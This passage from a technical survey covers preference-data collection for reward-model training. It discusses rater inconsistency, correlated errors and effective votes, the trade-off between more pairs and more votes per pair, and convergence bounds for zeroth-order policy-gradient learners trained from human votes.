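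Inconsistent raters can also shift the average verdict in one direction, which the usual models of noise don't account for. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. They compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. This happened in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about how harmful prompts are. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

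In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right. A habit of giving extreme scores could produce the same pattern, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 can hardly differ from their own earlier score by 15 points. The effect on pairwise comparisons may also be smaller, since they cancel out a rater's general harshness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

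A designer can run a similar check on the pilot by removing the least consistent quarter of raters and counting how many majority verdicts change. The count means little unless the designer compares it with the count after removing a random quarter instead, because verdicts on close pairs will change whichever raters are removed.

### Why agreement does not reveal shared error

Shared error is error that raters have in common when they judge the same pair. For example, they might all favour longer answers or overlook the same false claim. The correlation between their errors, rho, measures the size of the shared error. The votes alone cannot determine rho, because raters who agree may all be right or all be wrong.

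Two pools of raters can have the same agreement rate but different amounts of shared error. In one hypothetical pool, each rater independently picks the better answer 90% of the time on every pair. In a second, raters do the same on 80% of pairs, but on the other 20% the worse answer contains a persuasive mistake and each rater picks it 90% of the time. In both pools, ten raters typically split 9–1 on a pair, and the agreement rate is 82%. In the first pool, the correlation between raters' errors (rho) is 0, and the majority of ten raters is almost always right. In the second, rho is 0.53, and the majority is wrong on about a fifth of the pairs, even if many more raters vote.

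To tell the pools apart, the designer needs a reference answer for at least some pairs. The designer can build pairs with a known winner, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did by producing outputs at different levels of quality, or have experts discuss each pair. In the summarization dataset that Gooding and Mansoor describe, discussion raised agreement among researchers to about 95%, although discussion can also lead people to agree on the wrong answer. If the raters represent the public, there may be no correct answer beyond what the public prefers. The reference is then the vote share in a larger and more representative sample.

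Given reference answers, let e be the share of votes that are wrong, and c the share of rater couples who are both wrong about the same pair. Then

rho = (c − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If 25% of votes are wrong and errors are independent, two raters will both be wrong 6.25% of the time. If the pilot shows 8.1% instead, the correlation between their errors, rho, is about 0.1. With ten raters on each of 300 pairs, this estimate of rho is typically off by about 0.015. The same 3,000 votes would give a typical error of about 0.026 with two raters on each of 1,500 pairs, and 0.017 with thirty raters on each of 100 pairs. These figures come from a formula for normally distributed data, so they are only a guide for votes, but they support using about ten raters per pair when rho is near 0.1.

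Differences in difficulty between pairs also raise rho. If raters err independently 10% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, rho is 0.12 even though nothing misleads them. A close pair should get a divided vote, so the part of rho that comes from difficulty does not indicate an error in the vote share. The designer can remove most of it by calculating rho separately for pairs of similar difficulty, such as those the experts considered close.

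Designers without reference answers can fit a statistical model, but the result will depend on the model's assumptions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) estimate how attentive each chatbot user is from their votes between two language models. They point out that a fully attentive user with a 60% chance of preferring model A produces the same votes as a user who is attentive only 20% of the time, always prefers A when attentive, and otherwise picks at random. They solve this with outside knowledge, such as a few dozen expert labels that show how often A is really better. Repeating questions would also help if attentive people hold steady opinions. Under the formula of Liu and colleagues, the inattentive user would repeat only 60% of their answers.

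The Dawid-Skene method is a common way to estimate each rater's error rate without reference answers. It is a poor choice for measuring shared error because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models that often made the same mistakes. On one dataset, the labels it produced were correct 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than those from a plain majority vote.

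### Effective votes

Suppose each vote on a pair has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation rho. The average of M votes contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances of size rho × v, so its variance is

[Mv + M(M − 1) rho v] / M² = (v/M) × (1 + (M − 1) rho)

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

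effective votes = M / (1 + (M − 1) rho)

As M grows, this number approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it is named after Leslie Kish.

| Votes per pair (M) | rho = 0 | rho = 0.01 | rho = 0.05 | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 28.8 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 66.9 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
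| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

At rho = 0.1, a group of 1,000 raters gives as much information as 9.9 independent votes, and a group of 40 gives as much as 8.2. Splitting the 1,000 raters into 25 groups would therefore raise the typical error on each pair by only 10%. If the votes were independent, the same split would make the error five times as large. Even at a rho of 0.01, most of the votes in a group of 1,000 are redundant.

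Shared error also limits how much adding raters can reduce the bias from inverting the vote share. For a true gap of 1, that bias is about 0.006 with 200 independent votes. At rho = 0.1, 200 votes are equivalent to 9.6 independent ones, so the bias is about 0.12, and adding more raters would barely lower it.

Kohli provides some of the few measured values for people. Each item in the three datasets had labels from 100 people, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. Ten labels sampled from those 100 were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a rho between 0.08 and 0.16. These values are a rough guide at best, partly because the tasks were not preference judgments. The reference answer was also the majority label from the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct, while differences in difficulty between items would push rho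 up. Kohli's nine language models had a rho of 0.39 on one of the datasets and were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

More pairs can make up for shared error if it misleads raters toward the new policy on some pairs and away from it on others, because the errors then tend to cancel out. A bias toward long answers will not cancel out if the new policy writes longer answers. *JudgmentBench* tested for such a bias with 300 comparisons that reversed which output was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the better output. Longer outputs may deserve some of that preference, but the designer should at least know whether the two policies differ in length.

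Raters who talk to each other may also start to share errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites evidence that social influence makes correlated errors worse, so raters should vote before they see or discuss anyone else's answer.

### Workload, fatigue and drift

Splitting the pool can also reduce each rater's workload. If 1,000 pairs are divided among the groups, each rater judges all of their group's pairs, and each comparison takes 25 seconds, then a rater in an undivided pool works for about seven hours. With five groups the work takes 83 minutes, and with 25 groups it takes 17 minutes. The designer could instead keep each rater at 1,000 comparisons and cover more pairs, but only if the last few hundred votes are as good as the first.

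The evidence on long workloads is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers through many short tasks, such as answering questions about images. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.5% over their whole time on the platform, but the drop was not statistically significant. They also became faster with practice. But people who stay on a platform for a long time may be unusually steady, and comparing two long answers is harder than checking an image.

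*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger decline. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. They also sped up from about 20 seconds per label to 9, but speed had no clear relation to agreement.

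Timing predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches were more spread out and closer to exams, so the study cannot separate the effect of delay from fatigue and outside pressure. The students could not see each other's labels, but those working at the same time might have been talking, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

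Averages can hide sharp changes in individuals. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The paper chose these two because their changes were so clear, so they do not show how common such changes are. There is little evidence on preference votes. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined by the hour under all three voting methods it compared, but only five people used each method.

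Demanding questions may tire raters sooner. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared images of public spaces and made more than 42,000 comparisons over five two-week batches. Judging six criteria at once tired them, so the project used three at a time.

The designer can measure fatigue in the pilot by making its sessions as long as the real ones, spreading reference pairs and repeats throughout, and checking whether raters make more errors or contradict themselves more often near the end. Raters should each get the pairs in a different random order, because if everyone in a group judges the same pairs last, fatigue causes correlated errors on those pairs. A random order also keeps drift in a rater's judgments from favouring one policy. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a rater who marked phrases as annoying did so more often in a second batch,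 labelled on a different day. Because the phrases came in random order, the change affected all the categories alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

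## Choosing between more pairs and more votes per pair

A designer with a budget of 6,000 votes can collect one vote on each of 6,000 pairs, six votes on each of 1,000 pairs, or anything in between. If the learning rule inverts the vote share, the number of votes per pair, M, usually has to be at least in the tens to limit the bias of the inverted share. If the votes instead train a reward model by maximum likelihood, or estimate an average such as the share of votes that a new policy wins against an old one, the choice depends mainly on how much a new pair costs compared with another vote, and on how much of the variation in votes comes from the pairs.

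### The two-stage sampling formula

To estimate an average, the designer samples in two stages, first drawing N pairs and then drawing M raters for each pair. Let B be the variance between pairs and W the variance between votes on the same pair. Differences between pairs average out over N pairs, and differences between votes average out over all N × M votes, so

variance of the average = B / N + W / (N × M)

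If only votes cost money, the budget fixes N × M and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one vote per pair. Six votes per pair would give a better estimate of each pair's vote share, but estimating the average doesn't require an accurate share for any particular pair.

Producing a pair may also cost money. Suppose that each pair costs c_pair however many raters judge it, and each vote costs c_vote. The total cost is N × (c_pair + M × c_vote). Multiplying it by the variance cancels N and leaves

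B × c_pair + W × c_vote + B × c_vote × M + W × c_pair / M

For a fixed budget, the M that minimizes this expression also minimizes the variance. Only the last two terms depend on M. One rises with M and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best M = √[(c_pair / c_vote) × (W / B)]

If a pair costs ten times as much as a vote, and the variance within pairs is four times the variance between them, the best M is √40, or about 6. The designer can find the exact whole number by adding votes as long as M × (M + 1) is less than the product of the two ratios. Here a sixth vote is worthwhile because 5 × 6 is less than 40, but a seventh is not because 6 × 7 is more.

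The table applies these ratios to a budget equal to the cost of 16,000 votes, with an assumed variance of 0.05 between pairs and 0.20 within them. The numbers of pairs and votes are rounded.

| Votes per pair (M) | Pairs | Total votes | Typical error in the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,455 | 1,455 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 2,667 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1,143 | 4,571 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.91 |
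| 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 533 | 10,667 | 1.06 |
| 40 | 320 | 12,800 | 1.31 |

Small mistakes in M add little error. When six votes per pair is best, using four or ten raises the error by only 2%, but using one or 40 raises it by 44%.

### Finding the two ratios

If each side wins half the time, the pilot's agreement rate, a, gives the ratio of the variances:

W / B = (1 − a) / (a − 1/2)

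An agreement rate of 60% gives a ratio of 4, and a rate of 80% gives 0.67. The table shows the best number of votes for three agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Pair costs the same as a vote | Pair costs 10 votes | Pair costs 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 71.4% | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 80% | 1 | 3 | 8 |

A designer who estimates this ratio from too few pairs can easily get it wrong. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of its authors each judged 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the typical error in the 60% figure is about 7 percentage points. The ratio would be nearly 16 if the true rate were 53% and about 2 if it were 67%. This is one reason to run a pilot with several hundred pairs.

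This formula already accounts for shared error. If all the raters of a pair make the same mistake, the mistake varies from pair to pair but not from vote to vote, so the pilot's estimate of the variance between pairs includes it, which lowers the best M.

The cost of a pair relative to a vote depends on who or what produces the pairs. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled sample at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Their synthetic samples cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents for summarization. That price covered one language model writing a conversation with two candidate answers and another judging the answers. At these prices, a machine-written pair costs less than 2% as much as a human vote.

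A second vote is worthwhile only if the product of the two ratios is more than 2. At an agreement rate of 60%, the pair would have to cost at least half as much as a vote, or 65 cents, and at 71.4% it would have to cost about $1.95. Ordinary language-model answers to existing prompts are far cheaper than that, so one vote is best under the formula. Several votes could be best if specialists wrote each prompt, or if each trajectory required an hour on a physical robot. The cost of the pair excludes the time a rater spends reading the two answers, because every additional rater has to read them too.

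The calculation is different when a language model casts the votes, because its votes are also cheap. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each synthetic pair from the same model, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept the majority's choice. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so two votes on the same pair would agree at least 85% of the time. Under the formula, 32 votes would be the best number only if writing a pair cost over 2,000 times as much as a vote. The extra votes help cancel the model's bias toward one answer position, but two votes with the answers swapped would cancel much of that bias, and extra votes can't remove errors that the model makes every time.

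### When the votes train a reward model

The formula needs one change for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, as in the example where the only feature was whether an answer cited a source. Each vote adds p(1 − p)x² to the Fisher information about a feature's weight, where x is the difference between the two answers in that feature. The fifth vote on a pair adds as much as the first, so if the features account for everything that affects the votes, 1,000 votes on 200 pairs determine the weights about as precisely as 1,000 votes on 1,000 similar pairs.

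Real features miss some of what affects votes. For example, one answer may contain a joke that the features do not capture but most raters like, which makes every vote on that pair more likely to favor it. The designer can approximate this effect with the same two-stage formula by setting B to the part of the variance between pairs that the features do not explain. If the features explain three quarters of that variance in the example with ratios of 10 and 4, the ratio of the variances rises from 4 to 16 and the best M rises from 6 to 13. If pairs are free, the best M is still 1, though its advantage over repeated votes is smaller than it would be for an average.

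More pairs also help the model distinguish between features. With 500 features, 200 pairs can't determine all the weights, however many votes each pair receives, because they provide information about at most 200 independent directions in feature space. A thousand varied pairs could determine all the weights. Neural reward models have many more than 500 parameters, so coverage is probably more important for them than the simple formula suggests.

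The case for single votes is stronger when the designer keeps only the majority label. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, with M votes per pair and a fixed number of pairs, the variance of the fitted direction is proportional to 1/√M. But if the total number of votes is fixed, going from 4 to 16 votes per pair cuts the number of pairs to a quarter, so the variance doubles. A model fitted to the separate votes would have about the same variance in both designs, if the link function is correct.

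### One vote per item for comparing models

The strongest theoretical result in favor of collecting one vote per pair concerns evaluation. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how to allocate a fixed number of noisy labels to find out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate. A reward model is a binary classifier when it predicts which answer in a pair is better, so the result applies to comparing two reward models on fresh pairs.

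In Dorner and Hardt's setup, an odd number of raters label each item and the majority decides the label. The designer picks the classifier that matches more of these labels. Dorner and Hardt prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier.

Majority votes improve the labels too little to make up for the lost items. Suppose that each rater is right with probability q, and that one classifier is more accurate than the other by ε. The better classifier then gains an average lead of (2q − 1)ε per item. If q is 0.75 and ε is 0.1, the lead is 0.05. With three raters, the majority is right 84.4% of the time and the lead rises to 0.069, an increase of 37.5%. But random error in the average lead falls with the square root of the number of items, so using a third as many items raises that error by 73%. The gain from three raters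 is largest when q is close to one half, and even then it is only 50%.

This comparison suggests the result but does not prove it, because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong classifier. Dorner and Hardt prove it with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which that chance shrinks as the budget grows. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, many with small budgets, and found no exceptions beyond tiny differences they attribute to rounding.

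The advantage of labeling more items once, rather than fewer items several times, can be fairly large. Suppose one classifier is right on 80% of items and the other on 70%, their errors are independent, and each rater is right 75% of the time. With 300 labels in total, a normal approximation gives a 9% chance that the worse classifier wins or ties if each item gets one label, 15% if each gets three, and 18% if each gets five.

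Important exceptions to Dorner and Hardt's theorem arise when items are expensive, which the two-stage formula also covers, and when a designer needs to know how accurate a classifier is, not only which classifier is better. If raters are right 75% of the time, a classifier that is right on 80% of items will appear to be right on only 65%.

The theorem can also fail if raters make more mistakes on the items where the better classifier is right. Suppose two reward models disagree on some pairs, and the better model is right on 60% of those. Raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time where the better model is right, perhaps because the correct answers there are short and plain, but 70% of the time where the worse model is right. The better model will then match only 48% of single votes, so more pairs would make the designer more confident in the wrong model. Majority labels from 11 raters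 would still favour the worse model, but majority labels from 21 raters would favour the better one, which would match 50.6% of them.

This result depends on most raters choosing the correct label for each pair. Dorner and Hardt guarantee this by defining the correct label as the one that most of the whole rater population would choose.

Dorner and Hardt's proof also assumes that the designer fixes the number of votes per item in advance. It doesn't cover adaptive schemes, such as collecting a third vote only when the first two disagree. They say these schemes could make repeated votes more competitive.

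### Single and repeated votes in training

None of this proves that single votes are best for training, because a test only adds up agreements, while a model trained on the labels can learn their mistakes. Dorner and Hardt review earlier studies of training, which have conflicting results. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in 2008 that when labels were very noisy, some decision-tree learners did better with many labels per example than with single labels on more examples. Chen, Yu and Bowman found the opposite in 2021 for fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of noise. Lin and Weld reported in 2014 that the benefit of relabelling depended on the subject and on the settings of the learning algorithm.

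A plausible explanation is that some learners average over similar examples more than others. A decision tree can have branches with only a few examples, so one wrong label may determine its prediction there. A reward model with shared parameters combines votes from many similar pairs, which reduces the effect of a wrong vote on any one pair. The language-model result is therefore the better guide for a typical reward model, though a large network trained for too long can also memorize individual votes.

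A designer who already has several votes on each pair still has to choose whether to combine them. According to Dorner and Hardt, a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues found that a model learns better from separate labels than from aggregated ones if disagreement is common. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result for when the assumed link function is right.

### Simulations with one and five votes

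Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, simulated designs with one and five votes per text. They wanted to test whether language-model probabilities improve statistical analysis, so the simulation estimated regression coefficients and did not train a reward model. Each of the 2,000 artificial texts had its own probability of falling into each of three categories, and simulated raters drew votes from those probabilities. With five votes, the text's label was the category with the most votes.

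Wang and Li compared one vote per text with five, using budgets of 250, 500 and 1,250 judgments. At five votes per text, these budgets covered 50, 100 and 250 texts. With 500 judgments and no help from a language model, the typical error in the coefficients was 3.75 percentage points with one vote per text and 8.24 points with five, averaged over 2,000 repetitions.

The gap may not be decisive because, as Wang and Li warn, the two designs estimate different things. The most popular category among five votes depends more strongly on a text's characteristics than a single vote does. For example, one coefficient is 0.18 for single votes and 0.25 for the most popular category among five, so the errors are not on the same scale.

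The two-stage formula allows a fairer comparison. In this simulation, the variance between votes on a text is 12 times the variance between texts with the same characteristics. If the five-vote design had recorded the share of votes for each category instead of the winner, both designs would have estimated the same coefficients, and the error with five votes would have been about 14% larger than with one, or roughly 4.3 points instead of 3.75. Single votes would still have been more accurate because adding a text cost nothing beyond its vote, but most of the reported gap comes from discarding the vote shares. Because these raters were so noisy, a second vote per text would have been worthwhile if each new text had added a fixed cost of even a fifth of the cost of a vote.

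Wang and Li report simulation results at all three budgets only for the five-vote design combined with a language model's probabilities. In one setting, the error fell from 11.4 points with 250 judgments to 7.8 with 500 and 5.0 with 1,250, slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts. They do not report matching figures for one vote, so the designs can be compared only at the middle budget.

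### Varying the quality and quantity of labels

In the largest set of experiments on reward models, Sun and colleagues varied the number of labels and how often they were wrong, but did not collect several votes per pair. They trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts from two datasets. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of human raters. In one set of runs, they used 40,000 labels and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. In another, they held rater quality fixed and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They judged each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 answers to each new prompt.

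The usual logistic reward models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, their performance fell more than that of simpler models, which were trained to predict whether an answer would win its comparison without taking the other answer as input. The simpler models also did better at every number of labels in the second set of runs.

This suggests that a designer with noisy raters should change the reward model before paying for more votes. If 38% of votes are wrong, taking the majority of five votes per pair would reduce the share of wrong labels to 28% at best, and the same number of votes would label only 8,000 pairs instead of 40,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because most errors occur on close pairs, where a majority helps least. Even if every pair were equally difficult, reducing errors from 25% to below 10% would take about seven votes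 per pair.

Choosing different pairs can improve the labels without additional votes. Sun and colleagues calculate that, under one set of assumptions, 67.5% of labels are correct for randomly chosen answers to the same prompt. Doubling the spread of the rewards raises this to 77.8%, whereas taking the majority of three votes would raise it to 75.2% at best. In practice, they widened the gaps in reward by comparing answers to different prompts. This improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. However, software judged the pairs, and people may find it hard to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a mediocre poem.

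Drawing more candidate answers also widens the gaps. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets that pair the best of several candidates with one of the others. It recommends more candidates per prompt when votes are scarce, and fewer when generating answers is the bottleneck. More candidates make the winner clearer, but they leave fewer comparisons between answers of middling quality. With either method, the gaps should not be so wide that nearly all raters agree.

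### More pairs from the same source

Banerjee and colleagues compared quantity and quality by spending the same amount of money on human and synthetic data. At $1.30 a sample, $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs. The same sum could buy about 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness. They trained three small language models on the chosen answers, and then on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Another language model judged how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

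At equal spending, the synthetic data matched or beat the human data. But most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, after which additional synthetic pairs added little or made the model worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the synthetic data limited further gains, since one model wrote every pair and another judged them all. Human data caught up on helpfulness for two of the three models when its budget rose to $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs, but it never caught up on summarization.

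These results are a reason for caution about designs that collect only one vote on each of many pairs. A bias that all the raters share could set a similar limit, and the designer would then need different raters or better instructions.

The same experiments also suggest that training on too few pairs can make a model worse. One model won 41% of summary comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. It won 31% with 3,000 pairs, 42% with 6,000 and 52% with 10,000. A designer with 10,000 votes who collected five per pair would have 2,000 pairs, which is in the range where training made this model worse. Cleaner labels might have helped it recover with fewer pairs, but the experiment did not vary the number of votes per pair. The other two models started near zero and did not decline.

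### More raters with single votes

A design with one vote per pair can still use many raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the raters differ. They trained simulated robots with software raters that had different faults. Some chose partly at random, some gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and each reversed up to 20% of its answers. The program drew a rater at random for each judgment. On a walking task, a standard algorithm called PEBBLE scored about half as much with 100 such raters as with a perfect rater.

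Xue and colleagues repaired most of this damage without collecting more votes per pair. They restricted how far the reward model's predictions could vary and combined the predictions of several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The walking robot then did almost as well as it did with a perfect rater. On a running task, raising the strength of the restriction from 1 to 10 and then to 100 increased the score from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600.

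They also varied the number of raters on the running task. With a single imperfect rater, both PEBBLE and the new method did worse than PEBBLE with a perfect rater. With ten raters, the new method clearly outperformed PEBBLE, and with 100 its advantage was larger. They kept the number of votes per pair the same, so the experiment does not show whether repeated votes would have worked as well. Each result came from only five runs, and a single rater's result depends heavily on that rater's particular faults.

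The error in an average vote also depends on the number of raters. Suppose that each rater has a lasting tendency to favour the new policy or the old one, and that these tendencies typically differ from the pool's average by 10 percentage points. If ten raters share the work equally, their tendencies add a typical error of 3.2 points, however many pairs they judge. With 100 raters, this error is 1 point. A designer who collects one vote per pair should therefore spread the pairs over many raters.

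### What datasets collect

Published datasets follow no common rule for the number of raters per item, and those described earlier have anywhere from one to 100. Wang and Li used a dataset of news sentences with five judgments each and another of possible hate speech with one to five. Their sample from the hate-speech dataset had 7,082 judgments on 3,000 comments, an average of 2.4 each.

Project teams usually collect several labels per item to make the final label more accurate. Dorner and Hardt list many older image, language and medical datasets that use a majority vote, and note that test sets often get more labels per item than training sets. Their theorem implies that labeling the same items repeatedly is the wrong way to use extra labels if the test is only meant to rank models.

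Repeated votes are still useful for studying disagreement. Dorner and Hardt recommend that benchmark designers first collect several labels on a small sample, use them to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, and then collect single labels on many items. A preference project can likewise collect several votes per pair in a pilot and mostly single votes afterward. It should store every vote separately.

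## Splitting one panel among parallel learners

A zeroth-order learner that inverts vote shares needs many votes on each pair, unlike a reward model. Dividing a fixed pool of raters among several such learners can therefore speed up training but harm the final policy. Zhang and Ying tested this tradeoff in simulation with two algorithms. ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient) changes all the policy's parameters at once, while ZBCPG changes them in blocks.

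### One round of ZPG

In this section, d is the number of parameters in the policy, not a reward gap as in earlier formulas. Each round of ZPG has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v in the space of parameters, with length 1, and move the policy a distance μ along it to get a perturbed policy.
2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of trajectories, one from each policy.
3. Ask M raters to vote on each pair, and clip the share that favours the perturbed policy so that it stays just short of 0 and 1.
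4. Invert the link function on each share to estimate the reward gap in that pair, and average the N gaps.
5. Update the policy by the rule below, where α is the learning rate.

new parameters = old parameters + α × (d / μ) × (average gap) × v

For example, suppose 40 raters judge each of four pairs, and 29, 22, 12 and 33 favour the perturbed policy. With the logistic link, the gaps are 0.97, 0.20, −0.85 and 1.55, which average 0.47. With 100 policy parameters, μ = 0.25 and α = 0.0001, the policy moves about 0.019 along v. If the average had been negative, the policy would have moved the other way.

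Dividing by μ turns a difference in reward into a slope. The slope along one random direction captures only a small part of the gradient, which points in the direction where reward rises fastest. Averaged over many random directions, the slope times the direction equals the gradient divided by d, so multiplying by d restores the gradient's length.

ZBCPG differs only in the first step. It picks K of the d parameters and moves each one up or down by μ/√K, choosing the sign at random. A learner that changes only some parameters needs less memory, which matters for large networks. Several learners can also perturb different blocks at the same time, and the designer can combine their estimates into one update.

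### The convergence bound

Zhang and Ying prove the same bound for both algorithms. It limits the expected squared length of the gradient at a policy picked at random from the T rounds:

expected squared gradient ≤ constant × [Hd/T + d² √(log M / M) + Hd√d / √N]

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and the theorem scales rewards so that a whole trajectory earns between 0 and H. A gradient of zero means no small change would improve the policy. The policy could still be far from the best one, because the theorem only guarantees progress toward a zero gradient.

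The first term, Hd/T, is the error from stopping after a limited number of rounds, and it halves when the number of rounds doubles. The second term comes from estimating each pair's vote share with only M votes. More rounds or pairs do not reduce it, and quadrupling M reduces it by a little less than half. The third term arises because the better policy sometimes produces the worse trajectory by chance, and it halves when N quadruples.

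In the grid world used to test the algorithms, d is 100 and H is 20. With 1,000 rounds, 1,000 pairs, 1,000 votes per pair and the constant set to 1, the bound's three terms are 2, 831 and 632. Policies in that task earn average returns between about −6 and 3, so these values are almost certainly far above the real squared gradient. The bound is more useful for comparing how the terms grow than for predicting a return.

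The bound grows quickly with the number of parameters. To guarantee a squared gradient below ε, the total number of votes must be on the order of

d⁸H³/ε⁵ × log(d/ε)

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the number of votes needed by about 256, because it requires twice as many rounds, 16 times as many votes per pair and 8 times as many pairs. That many votes is enough in the worst case, but practical tasks may need far fewer.

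### Why the perturbation cannot be tiny

If reward could be measured exactly, a smaller perturbation would give a more accurate slope, because a curve is closer to straight over a short distance. Votes measure reward inexactly, and the algorithm divides their error by μ along with the real difference, so a small μ enlarges the error. In slides about the work, Zhang and Ying identify the biased estimate of the difference between policies as the challenge.

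Suppose the true slope along v is 0.5, curvature adds an error of 0.5μ to the estimated slope, and the votes add an error of 0.02 to the average gap. The table shows the resulting errors in the slope.

| Perturbation distance (μ) | Real gap from the slope | Error from curvature | Error from votes | Total error if they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
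| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

At a distance of 0.01, the error from the votes is four times the slope the algorithm is meant to measure. The best distance is 0.2, where the two errors are equal. If the vote error fell to 0.005, the best distance and the total error would both be 0.1. But in the theory the vote error falls only as 1/√M, so this improvement would take 16 times as many votes.

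The theorem balances the errors in the same way, by setting μ² in proportion to the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN). If the constants are 1 and there are 1,000 pairs, the distance μ is 0.25 with 1,000 votes per pair, 0.27 with 200 and 0.40 with 40. When measurements are exact, the usual choice is about 1/√(dT), or 0.003 over 1,000 rounds, roughly 80 times smaller than 0.25.

The proof's bound on the voting error is loose, however, because it limits the average absolute error on a pair, and chance errors partly cancel over 1,000 pairs. Systematic errors can cancel too. If the two policies are nearly identical, a pair is about as likely to have a gap of +3 as −3, and with the logistic link the votes overestimate the size of both gaps by the same amount. The average systematic error therefore shrinks with the perturbation. With logistic raters, a tiny perturbation fails mainly because it magnifies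 random noise from both the trajectories and the votes.

### Balancing votes and pairs

The bound also implies a ratio of votes per pair to pairs. If a learner has a fixed number of votes per round, N × M is constant, so raising M lowers N. Ignoring the logarithm, the sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal:

d² / √M = Hd√d / √N

Dividing both sides by d√d and squaring gives d/M = H²/N, so

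M/N = d/H²

In the grid world, d/H² is 100/400, or 0.25, so a learner with a million votes should collect about 500 votes on each of 2,000 pairs. This is only a rough guide. With 1,000 pairs, the ratio gives 250 votes per pair, but including the logarithm raises that to about 1,900, and the unknown constants could change it just as much.

The ratio becomes unreasonable for large networks. A policy with a billion parameters and 1,000 steps would have a ratio of 1,000, so with a million votes the designer would collect about 32,000 votes on each of 32 pairs. The designer would learn little about the policy from so few pairs. The bound weights vote errors by d² because it allows for the worst case, and it seems a poor guide at that scale.

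Suppose the parameters are divided among learners and the same bound applies to each learner's block. As the number of learners grows, the best number of pairs per learner stays the same, and the votes per pair fall in proportion to the size of the block. With five learners, each has 20 parameters and 200,000 votes, so the ratio is 0.05 and the best design is 2,000 pairs with 100 votes each. With 25 learners, each has four parameters and 40,000 votes, and the best design is 2,000 pairs with 20 votes each.

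### The splitting experiment

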